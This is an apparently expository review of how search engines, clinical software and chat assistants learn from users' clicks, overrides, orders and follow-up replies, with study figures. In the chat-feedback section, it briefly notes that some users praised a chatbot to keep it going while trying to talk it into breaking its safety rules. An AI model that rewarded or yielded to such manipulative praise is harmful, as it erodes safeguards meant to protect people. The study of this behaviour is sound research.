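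Kim and colleagues tested their method on 3,204 clicks that human judges had labeled, half of them satisfied, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dwell time alone | 56.8% |
| Dwell time, compared with typical times for similar clicks | 70.0% |
| Features of the query and page, without dwell time | 73.7% |
| Features of the query and page, with dwell time | 74.2% |
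| Features of the query and page, with the comparison to typical times | 80.9% |

Dwell time alone was barely better than guessing, and adding it to the other features made almost no difference. It became useful once the model took into account the normal dwell time for that kind of page.

However, the judges were estimating other people's satisfaction from the page and the surrounding queries, and like Baidu's annotators they may have lacked specialist knowledge. The model also adjusts for the page but not for the reader, so a difficult page raises the expected reading time for everyone, including people who read such pages every day.

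### Leaving without a click

Users who find the answer on the results page may never click, so there is no dwell time on a clicked page to measure. For example, a pharmacist who wants to know a drug's maximum daily dose may read it in the extract under the first result and close the window. Researchers call this good abandonment, but developers often treat a search without a click as a failure. Good abandonment becomes more common as search engines show more on the results page, and many now put an AI-written answer at the top.

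Experts can also finish a search without clicking in other ways. A researcher who searches for trials of a new treatment may want to know only whether anyone has published one, and she can infer from a list of irrelevant titles that nobody has. A lawyer may recognise a case from its name and need only the year. In the log, these searches look the same as those of a novice who understood none of the results and gave up.

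A second query soon afterwards doesn't necessarily mean the first search failed, because an expert who found her answer on the results page may be searching for the next part of her task. Telling such a query from a rewording of the first may take some knowledge of the subject.

### How experts search

The largest comparison of experts and other searchers is White, Dumais and Teevan's *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior* (2009). They followed users' web searches over time in medicine, finance, law and computer science, and inferred who was an expert from visits to a few hand-picked specialist sites. In medicine, for instance, they took searches that led to PubMed, the US government's search engine for biomedical research, as a sign of expertise.

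Experts and non-experts differed in their vocabulary, the sites they used and how they searched, and experts searched more successfully within their own field. The same three researchers, White, Dumais and Teevan (2016), describe the pattern in the patent application *Domain Expertise Determination*, which continues one they first filed in 2008. Experts' queries tend to be longer and more technical. Their sessions also tend to last longer and cover more sites, and experts tend to go back and follow a different path more often.

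White and colleagues identified experts by their visits to technical sites, which limits what the comparison can show. Patients with a rare disease who read research papers would count as medical experts, and doctors who rely on a subscription reference work might not. This definition also makes it unsurprising that experts visit technical sites. The differences in queries and success are more informative, although a study of logs has to infer success from behavior too. The rule may also find very few people. When other researchers applied the PubMed rule to a log of searches on AOL, a general web portal, it picked out only 0.004% of them.

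In the patent application's example, an astrophysicist who searches for "baking" and "cinnamon" may want a recipe for buns, while a professional chef may want to know how varieties of cinnamon behave in the oven. If both search for "Mars", the chef may want an introduction to the planet and the astrophysicist scientific papers. Each is an expert in one search and a novice in the other. A search engine trained on everyone's combined clicks will mostly learn what novices want from both queries, because novices outnumber experts. White and colleagues propose to estimate a user's expertise separately for each subject and to move the sites that experts visit up in other experts' results.

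Experts can have longer sessions even when they read each page quickly, because they open more pages. People tend to read faster about things they already know, and Kelly and Belkin found in earlier work that familiarity with a topic complicated the link between reading time and relevance. A developer who treated short page visits as failures and long sessions as signs of struggle would misinterpret both in an expert like this.

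The difficulty of the task also affects clicks and reading times. In one experiment, 40 people rated their knowledge of 409 medical subject headings and then searched for documents on five topics, three of which had very few relevant documents. On the difficult topics they spent longer on the results pages and opened more documents. But the effect of difficulty on document reading time depended on how much they knew about medicine. The researchers concluded that if a system doesn't know how much the user knows, time on the results page is a better sign of difficulty than time on the documents.

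Skill at searching, as opposed to knowledge of the subject, can also lengthen a search. Umemoto, Yamamoto and Tanaka (2016), in *How do Users Handle Inconsistent Information?*, reanalysed the logs of 30 people from one university who were looking for facts on which web pages disagreed, such as the year of the worst drought in the United States. Seven of them studied information retrieval and so knew how search engines work. They found a first possible answer about as fast as the others, but then kept searching for significantly longer. About half of their sessions lasted more than ten minutes, compared with less than a quarter of the others'. Towards the end they also seemed to concentrate on pages that supported the answer they eventually gave, while the others were still finding new possible answers.

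The seven also tended to be less satisfied when the answers they found conflicted (a correlation of −0.46), whereas the other 23 showed no such tendency (−0.02). The first correlation is based on 17 sessions and falls just short of statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, satisfaction is a poor way to compare the two groups. They were about equally satisfied on average, perhaps because many of the less skilled searchers did not notice or did not mind that the sources disagreed.

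### Two visits by one cardiologist

Suppose a cardiologist wants to check whether a patient with poor kidney function needs a lower dose of a blood thinner. She opens the guideline, goes straight to the table she remembers, reads one line and leaves after 12 seconds. Later she opens a review article that recommends a different dose. Surprised, she reads the methods section and looks up two of the trials the review cites. After four minutes she concludes that the review is wrong about one of them and closes it, annoyed.

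The 30-second rule labels the guideline as a failure and the review as a success, so a model that learns from these labels will rank the flawed review above the guideline. The adjusted thresholds don't help, since both pages are difficult and a visit to either would have to last more than 200 seconds to count as a success. The visit to the guideline falls short by more than three minutes, and the visit to the review still passes.

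A developer could set a lower minimum reading time for experts so that the guideline counts as useful. No minimum would exclude the review and still include the guideline, because she spent longer on the review, which was the bad page. Returning to the guideline would suggest that she found it useful, but she may have no reason to reopen a page she already trusts.

### PubMed's Best Match

PubMed is a good example of how a search engine for professionals uses clicks, because its developers have published how it works. For most of its history, it listed the newest articles first. In 2013 it added an option to sort by relevance, and in 2017 it replaced the formula behind that option with a system called Best Match, which Fiorini, Canese and colleagues describe in detail in *Best Match* (2018). By then PubMed held more than 28 million publications and handled about three million searches on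 a working day.

Best Match ranks articles in two stages. BM25, the word-counting formula that beat the click-trained models on Baidu's data, first orders the articles that match the query. A machine-learning model called LambdaMART then reorders the top 500. LambdaMART consists of many small decision trees and, like some of the Baidu models, learns from weighted pairs. It can't move up an article that BM25 ranks below the top 500, however useful readers have found that article.

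In *Towards PubMed 2.0*, Fiorini, Lipman and Lu (2017) report using over 150 ranking signals, including an article's publication type, its date, and how often people viewed its abstract in the past year. When the developers removed signals to see which mattered, the year of publication, past use and the BM25 score were the most important.

The developers had no large set of expert relevance judgments to train on, so they used clicks. They needed queries that many people had typed and whose results those people had acted on. In 2016, users ran about 150,000 relevance-sorted queries a month, but only hundreds of these (less than 1%) met the threshold. The final dataset contained about 46,000 queries, with 70% used for training and the rest for testing.

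Because more than 87% of PubMed queries are unique, that threshold meant the model learned only from a small minority of popular queries. A specialist who asks an unusual question contributes nothing to the training data, but the model still ranks her results. What it learned from common queries may still apply to rare ones, since its inputs are general features such as the date and the number of matching words. Fiorini and colleagues report that click-through improved for infrequent queries as well as popular ones.

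The developers acknowledge that the dataset may also label a relevant article as irrelevant because nobody reached it, or a useless one as relevant because somebody clicked it. They had not corrected for position bias, though they were experimenting with ways to do so.

In the first evaluation, on the queries they had kept back, Best Match scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the old relevance formula scored 0.15. But the scores were again based on users' clicks, so they show that the model had learned to predict what PubMed users click on.

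The second evaluation used live searches. From March to June 2017, when users chose to sort by relevance, PubMed used Best Match for a quarter of the searches and the old formula for the rest. The table shows the share of searches in which the user clicked at least one of the top results.

| Ranking | Searches | Click in the top 20 | Click in the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 133.8 million | 32% | 20% |
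| Old relevance formula | 7.5 million | 36% | 25% |
| Best Match | 2.5 million | 39% | 28% |

Fiorini and colleagues' main figure, an increase of over 20%, compares Best Match with the newest-first list (39% against 32%). But users chose whether to sort by date or relevance, probably according to what they were looking for. Someone checking for this week's papers may well see from the titles that there is nothing new and leave without clicking. Comparing Best Match with the old relevance formula is fairer, because PubMed itself divided those searches between the two. That comparison showed an increase of about 8% for the top 20 results and 12% for the top three, which is still a large improvement by industry standards.

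Those extra clicks don't show whether doctors became better informed, since a more enticing title could produce them as easily as a more useful article. Searches without clicks are just as hard to interpret. In 61% of Best Match searches, users clicked none of the first 20 results. Some of them must have failed to find what they wanted and others had seen enough, but the measure counts both the same way.

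PubMed made Best Match the default in 2020. Two McGill University librarians, Kiester and Turp (2022), object in *Artificial intelligence behind the scenes* that a user may click the best of a poor set of results, or the first mildly relevant one. They also worry about a feedback loop, in which the searches that happen to qualify for training shape what everyone sees. This is plausible because past views are a ranking signal, and an article near the top gets more views, which help keep it there. Kiester and Turp don't measure the effect.

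Kiester and Turp's most telling point is that a doctor should prefer a recent systematic review, which gathers all the trials on a question, to an older trial that it has overturned, even if the old trial's title matches the query word for word. They report that in some recent test searches, articles well over ten years old appeared in the top ten results. They give no count, so it isn't clear how common this is. Doctors in a hurry may click the old trial anyway, and the model would learn from those clicks.

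### One good paper or all of them

A doctor with a patient waiting usually needs one good paper, but people who write systematic reviews need every relevant trial, because leaving some out can change the conclusion. Suppose 40 trials bear on a question and PubMed's Best Match ranking puts 12 of them in the first 20 results. The doctor opens one, finds her answer and leaves. A reviewer who stopped at the same 20 results would miss 28 trials, but if she opened one of the 12, her click would look the same as the doctor's.

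Clicks provide information only about the articles on the screen, but the reviewer worries about those the search has not yet found. The usual scores for ranking quality have the same problem because they give most weight to the top of the list.

A careful reviewer therefore doesn't rely on the ranking. She downloads every record that matches her query and screens the titles and abstracts elsewhere. Best Match doesn't hurt her search, because it changes only the order of the results, but PubMed gets no clicks from which to learn what she needed. If she screens on the site, she may save the obviously relevant trials directly and open only the doubtful ones, so her clicks mark the articles she was least sure about. Her query may also run to dozens of terms, and probably too few other people have typed it for it to qualify for the training data.

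A systematic reviewer's judgments are also recorded in her published review, which lists the trials she included and usually the search that found them. Developers could use these lists of trials, which reflect decisions she made after reading the papers, to check how many of the relevant trials a ranking places high enough for a reviewer to find.

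## What do doctors' overrides and orders show about learning from professional decisions?

Medicine is a good place to test how well experts' actions reflect what the task required. A doctor who prescribes a drug has more at stake than a reader who clicks a search result, and other people can check her decision. Prescribing software logs the warnings it shows and which ones she overrides. Reviewers can judge from the patient's chart whether she was right, and the chart may also show whether the patient was harmed.

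### Overrides checked against patients' charts

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 24,849 warnings about drug interactions from 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The warnings concerned combinations likely to cause serious injury, and the hospitals had already worked to reduce false alarms. Prescribers accepted 40% of the warnings and overrode the rest. Reviewers looked at 496 overrides and judged 338 (68.2%) appropriate. Most of the other 158 put patients at risk of harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

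Software at the same practices also warned prescribers when a drug or dose was unsuitable for a patient with weak kidneys. Cho, Slight and colleagues' (2014) *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 such warnings over the same three years. Reviewers judged only 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function had dropped briefly or was close to the threshold for the warning.

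Neither sample represents all prescribers. Slight and colleagues took their 496 overrides from the 62 people with the highest override rates. Cho and colleagues also took more cases from heavy overriders, but found that they were right almost as often as other prescribers (28.4% vs. 31.6% of the time).

Results vary widely elsewhere too. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Across the studies, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For kidney warnings, the share judged appropriate was 27% in one study and 87.5% in another, in intensive care. Only five of the 23 studies looked for harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

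Some of this variation comes from the reviewers. Two of the studies covered the same years and found the same override rate for drug-interaction warnings, about 60%, but reviewers judged 12% of the overrides appropriate in one study and 68% in the other. Reviewers within a team usually agreed closely, because they had settled on common criteria first. Chart review is a better check than the log alone, but it still depends on the reviewers' judgement of what counts as a good reason.

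The reasons doctors give for overrides don't reliably show what they go on to do. The software in the Harvard practices made prescribers choose a reason from a menu, and the most common choice was "will monitor as recommended". Slight and colleagues checked 121 appropriate overrides with that reason and found that the prescriber had ordered the monitoring in only 43. Across all the appropriate overrides, staff physicians carried out the intended action less often (about 47% of cases) than less senior prescribers did (about 75%). Some of the senior doctors may have had good grounds for skipping a test, but a developer who assumed that the menu choice described the patient's actual care would often be wrong.

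### What a system would learn from overrides

A developer who wants to interrupt doctors less might train the software to switch off any kind of warning that doctors override more than half the time. The table shows what this rule would do to the two sets of warnings from the Harvard practices. The estimates assume that the reviewed overrides were typical, which is only roughly true.

| | Drug-interaction warnings | Kidney warnings |
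|---|---|---|
| Warnings shown | 24,849 | 4,120 |
| Overridden | 14,966 (60.2%) | 3,221 (78.2%) |
| Reviewed overrides judged appropriate | 68.2% | 29.4% |
| Estimated appropriate overrides | 10,200 | 950 |
| Estimated inappropriate overrides | 4,800 | 2,270 |
| Warnings that prescribers accepted | 9,883 | 899 |

The rule would switch off both kinds. It would spare prescribers about 11,000 warnings they were right to dismiss, but it would also remove almost 11,000 they had accepted. It would remove about 7,000 more that they had wrongly dismissed. Losing those would do little immediate harm, since nobody had acted on them, but the hospital would lose the chance to make them more convincing.

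If the developer could switch off only one kind of warning and chose by override rate, it would be the kidney warnings, because doctors dismissed those more often. Yet about seven in ten of those dismissals were mistakes. The system would have correctly learned that doctors don't want these warnings, but would have treated that as evidence that patients don't need them.

Tailoring the rule to each prescriber would have a similar problem. The 25 prescribers with the most overrides of kidney warnings dismissed 95% of the warnings they received, so a personalised system would stop showing them these warnings. But they were right in only 28.4% of the overrides that reviewers checked.

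### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for such mistakes is alert fatigue. When software shows many irrelevant warnings, users get into the habit of dismissing them all, including the few that matter. (Programmers can fall into the same habit when an AI agent keeps asking them to approve its actions.) Once doctors have this habit, an override no longer shows that they considered the warning and disagreed with it.

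Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, give the strongest evidence in the doctors' favour. They reviewed 382 warnings of types that doctors often overrode, all from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. Only 28 were relevant to the patient. They judged the doctors' responses appropriate in 92.4% of cases, which suggests that the software was at fault far more often than the doctors.

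However, a doctor who overrode all 382 warnings without reading them would have been right 92.7% of the time, so we can't tell from the high score whether doctors used good judgement or acted out of habit. Doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant warnings (96%) and 15 of the 28 relevant ones (54%), so they were clearly paying some attention but still overrode more than half of the warnings that mattered.

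The hospital's log classed 182 of the 382 warnings as not overridden because the doctor had changed or deleted the order. But when Park and colleagues read the records, they found that in about 155 of those cases the doctor had ordered the same thing again for the same patient within 48 hours. As a result, the log's labels were almost no help in identifying relevant warnings. Of the warnings classed as overridden, 7% were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those classed as accepted.

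After the researchers corrected the labels, 4% of the overridden warnings were relevant, compared with 13 of the remaining 27 (48%). The numbers are small, and the reviewers often disagreed at first about individual cases. Still, doctors' behavior became much more informative once the researchers checked what happened after the first action.

### Using overrides to find broken alerts

Override counts also help find warnings that need attention. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, used them at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system with about 1,500 pop-up alerts. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides over six months. The counts let a panel of more than thirty staff discuss the worst alerts, since nobody could have reviewed all 1,500 in detail.

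Nurses overrode one of the eleven, an alert about suicidal patients, 98% of the time. A system that learned from overrides would have switched it off. The panel found that the alert responded to diagnoses such as depression on a patient's general list of problems, even if the patient was in hospital for something else, and that it gave nurses no way to act on it directly. The hospital still needed to identify patients at risk of suicide, using an alert that picked out the right patients and appeared when a nurse could act on it.

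The panel found different causes for overrides of other alerts. Doctors dismissed a reminder to check a patient's home medicines 99% of the time, partly because the reminder appeared if they opened the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Other reminders existed to satisfy regulators. An alert about infection precautions began to produce many more overrides in April 2023, although nobody had changed the software. In interviews, staff linked the rise to the end of universal masking for COVID-19. The override counts helped the hospital identify which alerts to investigate, but it needed staff to explain what had gone wrong.

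### Learning to order from past orders

Some systems learn from doctors' orders instead of their reactions to warnings. When doctors admit a patient with pneumonia, for example, they often use an order set, a checklist of tests and drugs that a hospital committee writes for such cases. Committees find it hard to keep hundreds of these up to date. A model trained on past orders can suggest what doctors usually order for similar patients.

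Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *ClinicNet*, trained such a model on the records of 57,624 patients at Stanford's hospital. Each training example describes a patient at one moment, including their diagnoses, test results and earlier orders. For each of 1,639 common orders, the example also has a label, *y*, which is 1 if a doctor placed that order within the next 24 hours and 0 otherwise. The model, a neural network, predicts a probability *p* for each order, and training reduces this error:

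error = −[*w* × *y* × log *p* + (1 − *y*) × log(1 − *p*)]

The weight *w* sets how much the error increases when the model fails to predict an order the doctor placed. The formula does not include what happened to the patient, so if doctors regularly order a useless scan, the model reduces its error by recommending it.

The developers trained ClinicNet on records from before 2011 and tested it on later ones. When doctors used an order set, 32% of the model's suggestions matched orders that they placed within a day, compared with 15% of the items in the order set. (This share is called precision.) Both approaches included just under half of the orders that doctors placed, but ClinicNet did so with about half as many suggestions for doctors to read.

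But agreement with doctors is an odd standard for a checklist, which is partly meant to remind them of things they forget. In the Harvard practices, prescribers often promised to monitor a patient and then didn't order the test. A model trained on those records would learn that the test usually doesn't follow the prescription. A committee's checklist that included the test would lose precision each time a doctor forgot it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors' decisions are "not a true gold standard", but say that checking so many decisions against expert opinion or patients' outcomes is largely infeasible.

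The model also omits unusual orders. The researchers kept only order types that appeared at least 256 times, which left 1,639 of 14,914 types but over 90% of all orders placed. The model probably could not suggest a specialist's unusual but correct choice, much as PubMed's ranking model learned nothing from rare queries.

Researchers tested the obvious remedy of imitating only the best doctors, using records from 2010 to 2013 at a teaching hospital. They compared the death rate among each clinician's patients with the rate expected for such patients, and identified 397 clinicians with unusually low mortality and 110 with unusually high mortality. They then trained separate recommenders on patients of the low-mortality group, the high-mortality group and all clinicians.

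The researchers measured how well each recommender ranked orders that clinical guidelines support above orders that the guidelines don't support. On this scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Across six common diagnoses, the model trained on all clinicians scored 0.86 to 0.91, the one trained on the low-mortality group scored 0.79 to 0.84, and the hospital's own order sets scored 0.65 to 0.77. The three ranked the same way when the researchers compared the suggestions with the care of patients who had done better than expected.

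This is good evidence for learning from ordinary practice, since the model matched guidelines more closely than the committees' checklists did. It is weaker evidence that the choice of doctors doesn't matter. The model for all clinicians was trained on data from 5,230 patients and the model for the low-mortality group on data from 1,046, so the larger sample may explain why the all-clinician model did better. Death rates are also a crude measure of a doctor's skill, because many people treat each hospital patient.

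Learning from a large group of doctors helps most when they make different mistakes, because those mistakes tend to cancel out. If most of them make the same mistake, such as wrongly dismissing kidney warnings, a model trained on all of them will learn to make it too, however large the group is.

### Predicting from doctors' suspicions

Imitation can be harder to notice in a model that predicts what will happen to a patient. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A model can learn that patients who get this test are at higher risk, even if it isn't given the result. Its predictions will then be quite accurate, but mostly because they reflect what the doctor already suspected.

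Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could predict in this way. They used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The records listed the tests, drugs and procedures the hospitals charged for, but no test results or measurements such as blood pressure. The researchers gave the model the first day's charges and basic details about the patient and the admission, then compared its predictions with published results from models that used full medical records. The scores use the same scale as above, where 0.5 is chance.

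| Outcome | Billing records | Full medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The billing model scored nearly as well as the others despite some handicaps. For instance, if a patient arrived at 11:30 p.m., its first day of data covered only half an hour, while the other models had a full 24 hours. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be inferring what doctors already think from what they do. They suggest that a model should beat the billing model's scores before anyone claims that it can guide doctors' decisions about individual patients.

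The comparison doesn't prove that the full-record models relied on doctors' suspicions. Two models can get similar scores for different reasons, and these used data from different hospitals and patients. A better test is whether a model still works before doctors have acted.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, did this for a widely used model from Epic, a medical-record software company. Every 20 minutes, the model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and sepsis occurred in 4.9% of them.

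The model scored 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Doctors had often already started antibiotics or blood tests by then, so the researchers also scored the model on only the predictions made before the first such step. The score fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Of the patients the model flagged that early, 5% developed sepsis, about the same share as among all patients.

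The sepsis model's warnings were least reliable when they could have helped doctors most. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says they suspect that some of the model's data encodes doctors' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally. Models also have less data early in a hospital stay, which may explain part of the fall in accuracy.

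Other evidence suggests the problem is not universal. A preregistered study of 65,241 intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital examined the hypothesis that sepsis models mostly learn how intensively staff test and treat a patient, but the results did not confirm it. Removing that information lowered the model's score by only 0.003, from 0.901, at the Boston hospital, but by 0.076 in records from 208 hospitals across the United States.

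A model may have used doctors' behavior even if removing that data causes only a small loss, because the remaining data may carry much the same information. In a separate analysis of the Boston hospital's records, models predicting sepsis scored 0.912 using only the pattern of test orders, 0.924 using only test results and vital signs, and 0.926 using both. A model with access to both could do well while relying on either one.

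This matters when the doctor's suspicion turns out to be wrong. Suppose she orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model that has learned from the order may still rate the patient as high-risk. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that she might then order more tests to explain the rating, even though it only reflects her earlier suspicion.

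### Learning from imperfect decisions

Developers could try to separate doctors' good decisions from their bad ones and learn from both. The simplest way is to imitate the treatment of patients who survived and avoid that of patients who died, but a patient can survive a bad decision or die despite excellent care. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore judge each step of the treatment separately.

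They tested the method on sepsis, using records from 12,305 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, the model chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The method has two phases.

In the first phase, a rule written with clinical experts flags poor decisions. In one version, a treatment step gets a point for each bad sign that follows it: worsening organ failure, lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) rising above a set level, and blood pressure falling below a set level. The rule flags steps that score above the average for patients in a similar condition. The researchers then train three models to choose treatments. One imitates the flagged steps, one imitates the other steps while avoiding the flagged ones, and one mixes the choices of the first two in equal parts.

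In the second phase, all three models choose treatments for a separate set of patients. The researchers train a reward function to give the good model's choices the highest total score and the bad model's the lowest. For two sequences of choices, with total scores *C*(better) and *C*(worse), training reduces a quantity that includes:

−log σ(*C*(better) − *C*(worse))

Here σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the error shrinks as the better sequence's score rises further above the other's. A final model then learns, through reinforcement learning, to choose treatments that score highly. Because it is trained to raise the score instead of to copy doctors, it can recommend treatments they seldom chose.

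The estimated death rate was 11.87% under the new model, 14.76% under the best competing method and 21.36% under the doctors' actual decisions. In a second test, on 1,601 people with diabetes in Singapore, the estimated share with poorly controlled blood sugar was 58.2% under the new model, 66.4% under the best competing method and 73.6% under the doctors' decisions.

However, nobody treated a patient according to the model's advice. Perera and colleagues estimated its performance from old records, giving more weight to cases in which doctors had happened to do what the model would recommend. The basic weight for a decision is:

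weight = probability that the model would choose the treatment ÷ probability that doctors chose it

This weighting resembles the correction for clicks on low-ranked results and has the same weakness when the denominator is small. The test records contained 37,915 treatment decisions by doctors, but after weighting they provided only as much information as about 860 decisions. The researchers also estimated death rates indirectly. They grouped past patients by the total reward the model predicted for them and used the death rate in each group.

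The rule that flags bad decisions may also flag a treatment because of a decline that the doctor expected. If she notices that a patient looks worse than the measurements suggest and gives a stronger drug, the patient may deteriorate anyway. The record then shows the drug followed by a decline, while patients with similar measurements did better without it. The model would learn to avoid the drug, and an evaluation on the same kind of records could repeat the mistake.

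The model recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did. Perera and colleagues cite clinical trials that support greater use of these drugs. Those trials are stronger evidence than the estimated death rates because they come from outside the records. The researchers also call for prospective trials of the method itself, which would follow patients whose doctors had received its advice.

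## What can be learned from how people reply to a chat assistant?

When a doctor overrides a warning, the system records a click and perhaps a reason chosen from a menu. Someone using a chat assistant can write back and explain what was wrong with the answer. A developer can learn much more from the user's next message than from a click, but first has to work out whether the message is about the previous answer.

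### Sorting the replies

Liu and colleagues sort feedback into five kinds, one positive and four negative. They count other messages, such as a new task, as no feedback. The table shows how this scheme would apply to the tax lawyer who asked whether a ruling covers her client's sale of a business.

| Kind of reply | What the lawyer might write | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, exactly what I needed." | Positive |
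| Correction | "No, that ruling is about selling shares, not assets." | Negative |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's not right." | Negative |
| Rephrasing | "I mean a sale where the buyer takes only the assets." | Negative |
| Request for clarification | "Which tax years does that cover?" | Negative |
| New task | "Now draft an email to the client." | No feedback |

Requests for clarification are the hardest to label. A lawyer's question about tax years may show that the answer was incomplete. But if she asks, "Would it matter if the business also owned land?", she has understood the answer and found it good enough to build on. Both messages ask for more information, so a classifier could easily count both as complaints.

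Other schemes would treat her question differently. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes only two classes. A "refinement" tries to fix a failed answer and counts as negative, while a "follow-up" shows that the user's goal was met and counts as positive. The question about land would probably count as a success under this rule, but so might a change of subject by someone who had given up. The most cautious of Kongsilp's systems for reading users' reactions learns nothing from a new request made without comment. If the lawyer had begun with "Great, now can you also", it would have counted the answer as a success at half weight.

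Wang and colleagues accept that a single follow-up may reflect a change of topic or the next step of a task, so their method, UPSHIFT, uses many conversations with the same person. It measures how the model's internal state differs between its first answer and the one it gives after feedback, averages this difference over the user's sessions, and adds the average to the model's state when that user asks something new. In tests with 40 simulated users, a judge playing the user clearly preferred the adjusted answers. Averaging helps find lasting preferences, such as a wish for derivations, but it would discard the lawyer's correction about asset sales, which she needed to make only once.

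Once a message has a label, the developer can use its polarity (whether the user liked the answer) or its content. With polarity alone, a correction to one sentence of a four-paragraph answer counts against the whole answer. The content is more useful if the user is right, because the developer can see what to change.

### How common feedback is

Liu and colleagues studied two public logs of chatbot conversations. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat from a service that gave people free access to a chatbot in exchange for their conversations. The researchers labeled every follow-up message in just over a hundred conversations. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

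These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier collection of examples of feedback, every conversation in the sample had at least one follow-up, and the scheme counts requests for more information as negative. Finding feedback automatically was difficult. A small commercial language model found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

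Praise was an unreliable guide to good answers. Prompts that led to praise were better written than average in WildChat but the worst written in LMSYS, where many came from users who praised the model to keep it going while they tried to talk it into breaking its safety rules. In both logs, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward some answers to these toxic or manipulative prompts.

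### Does feedback improve the model?

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to replace those that had drawn negative feedback, giving it either the user's original message alone or the complaint as well. They trained two small models on the new answers and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. The table shows the scores for one of the small models, Vicuna-7B, trained on new answers from WildChat conversations.

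| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Logged answers, using only the polarity of the reply | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to randomly chosen messages | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers where the old one drew a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint's content gave the best result on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. The other small model, Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern with WildChat data. On WildBench it scored 56.2 after training on random messages and 31.8 after training on answers that took the complaint into account. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

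Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback helps models improve their answers, but that the usual tests miss this. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and planted an error in each, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without a simulated complaint that explained how to fix the problem. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it, while the smaller one fixed 80.8% and 49.2%. On 1,000 answers from real conversations, the gains were 16 to 27 percentage points, with the smaller model rising from 26% to 53%.

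They then had a strong language model choose between the two revisions. Overall, this judge preferred the revisions the larger model made without feedback, although these fixed fewer errors. Even where only the revision made with feedback had removed the planted error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time, and the figure was 34% in the real conversations. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favoured over the correction the user had asked for. The judge may also overlook the same errors as the model it is judging. When the larger model acted as judge, it was right in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error unaided, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback.

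The evidence from planted errors is strong, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. But the complaints were unusually helpful. When the complaints were limited to saying that the answer was wrong, the gains shrank to 3–10 points.

The results from real conversations are weaker. A revision counted as successful there if it did what the user had asked. That is easier for a model that has seen the request, and the user may have been mistaken. The automatic check also agreed poorly with a human annotator: agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

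The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint helps a model repair the answer the user complained about, but they did no training. Liu and colleagues' negative result concerns whether training a model on repaired answers helps it answer new questions. The judge's bias does undermine one of their comparisons, in which a scoring model preferred the answer written using the complaint only 48% of the time, even when the scoring model was shown the complaint. GPT-4 graded WildBench, so bias may have lowered those scores too. But GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, where the same training gave Vicuna its best result, so bias against feedback can't be the whole explanation.

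### Learning from the next message, token by token

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for using replies without labeling them or writing new answers. A language model produces text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The method checks how those probabilities would have changed if the model had known how the user would reply.

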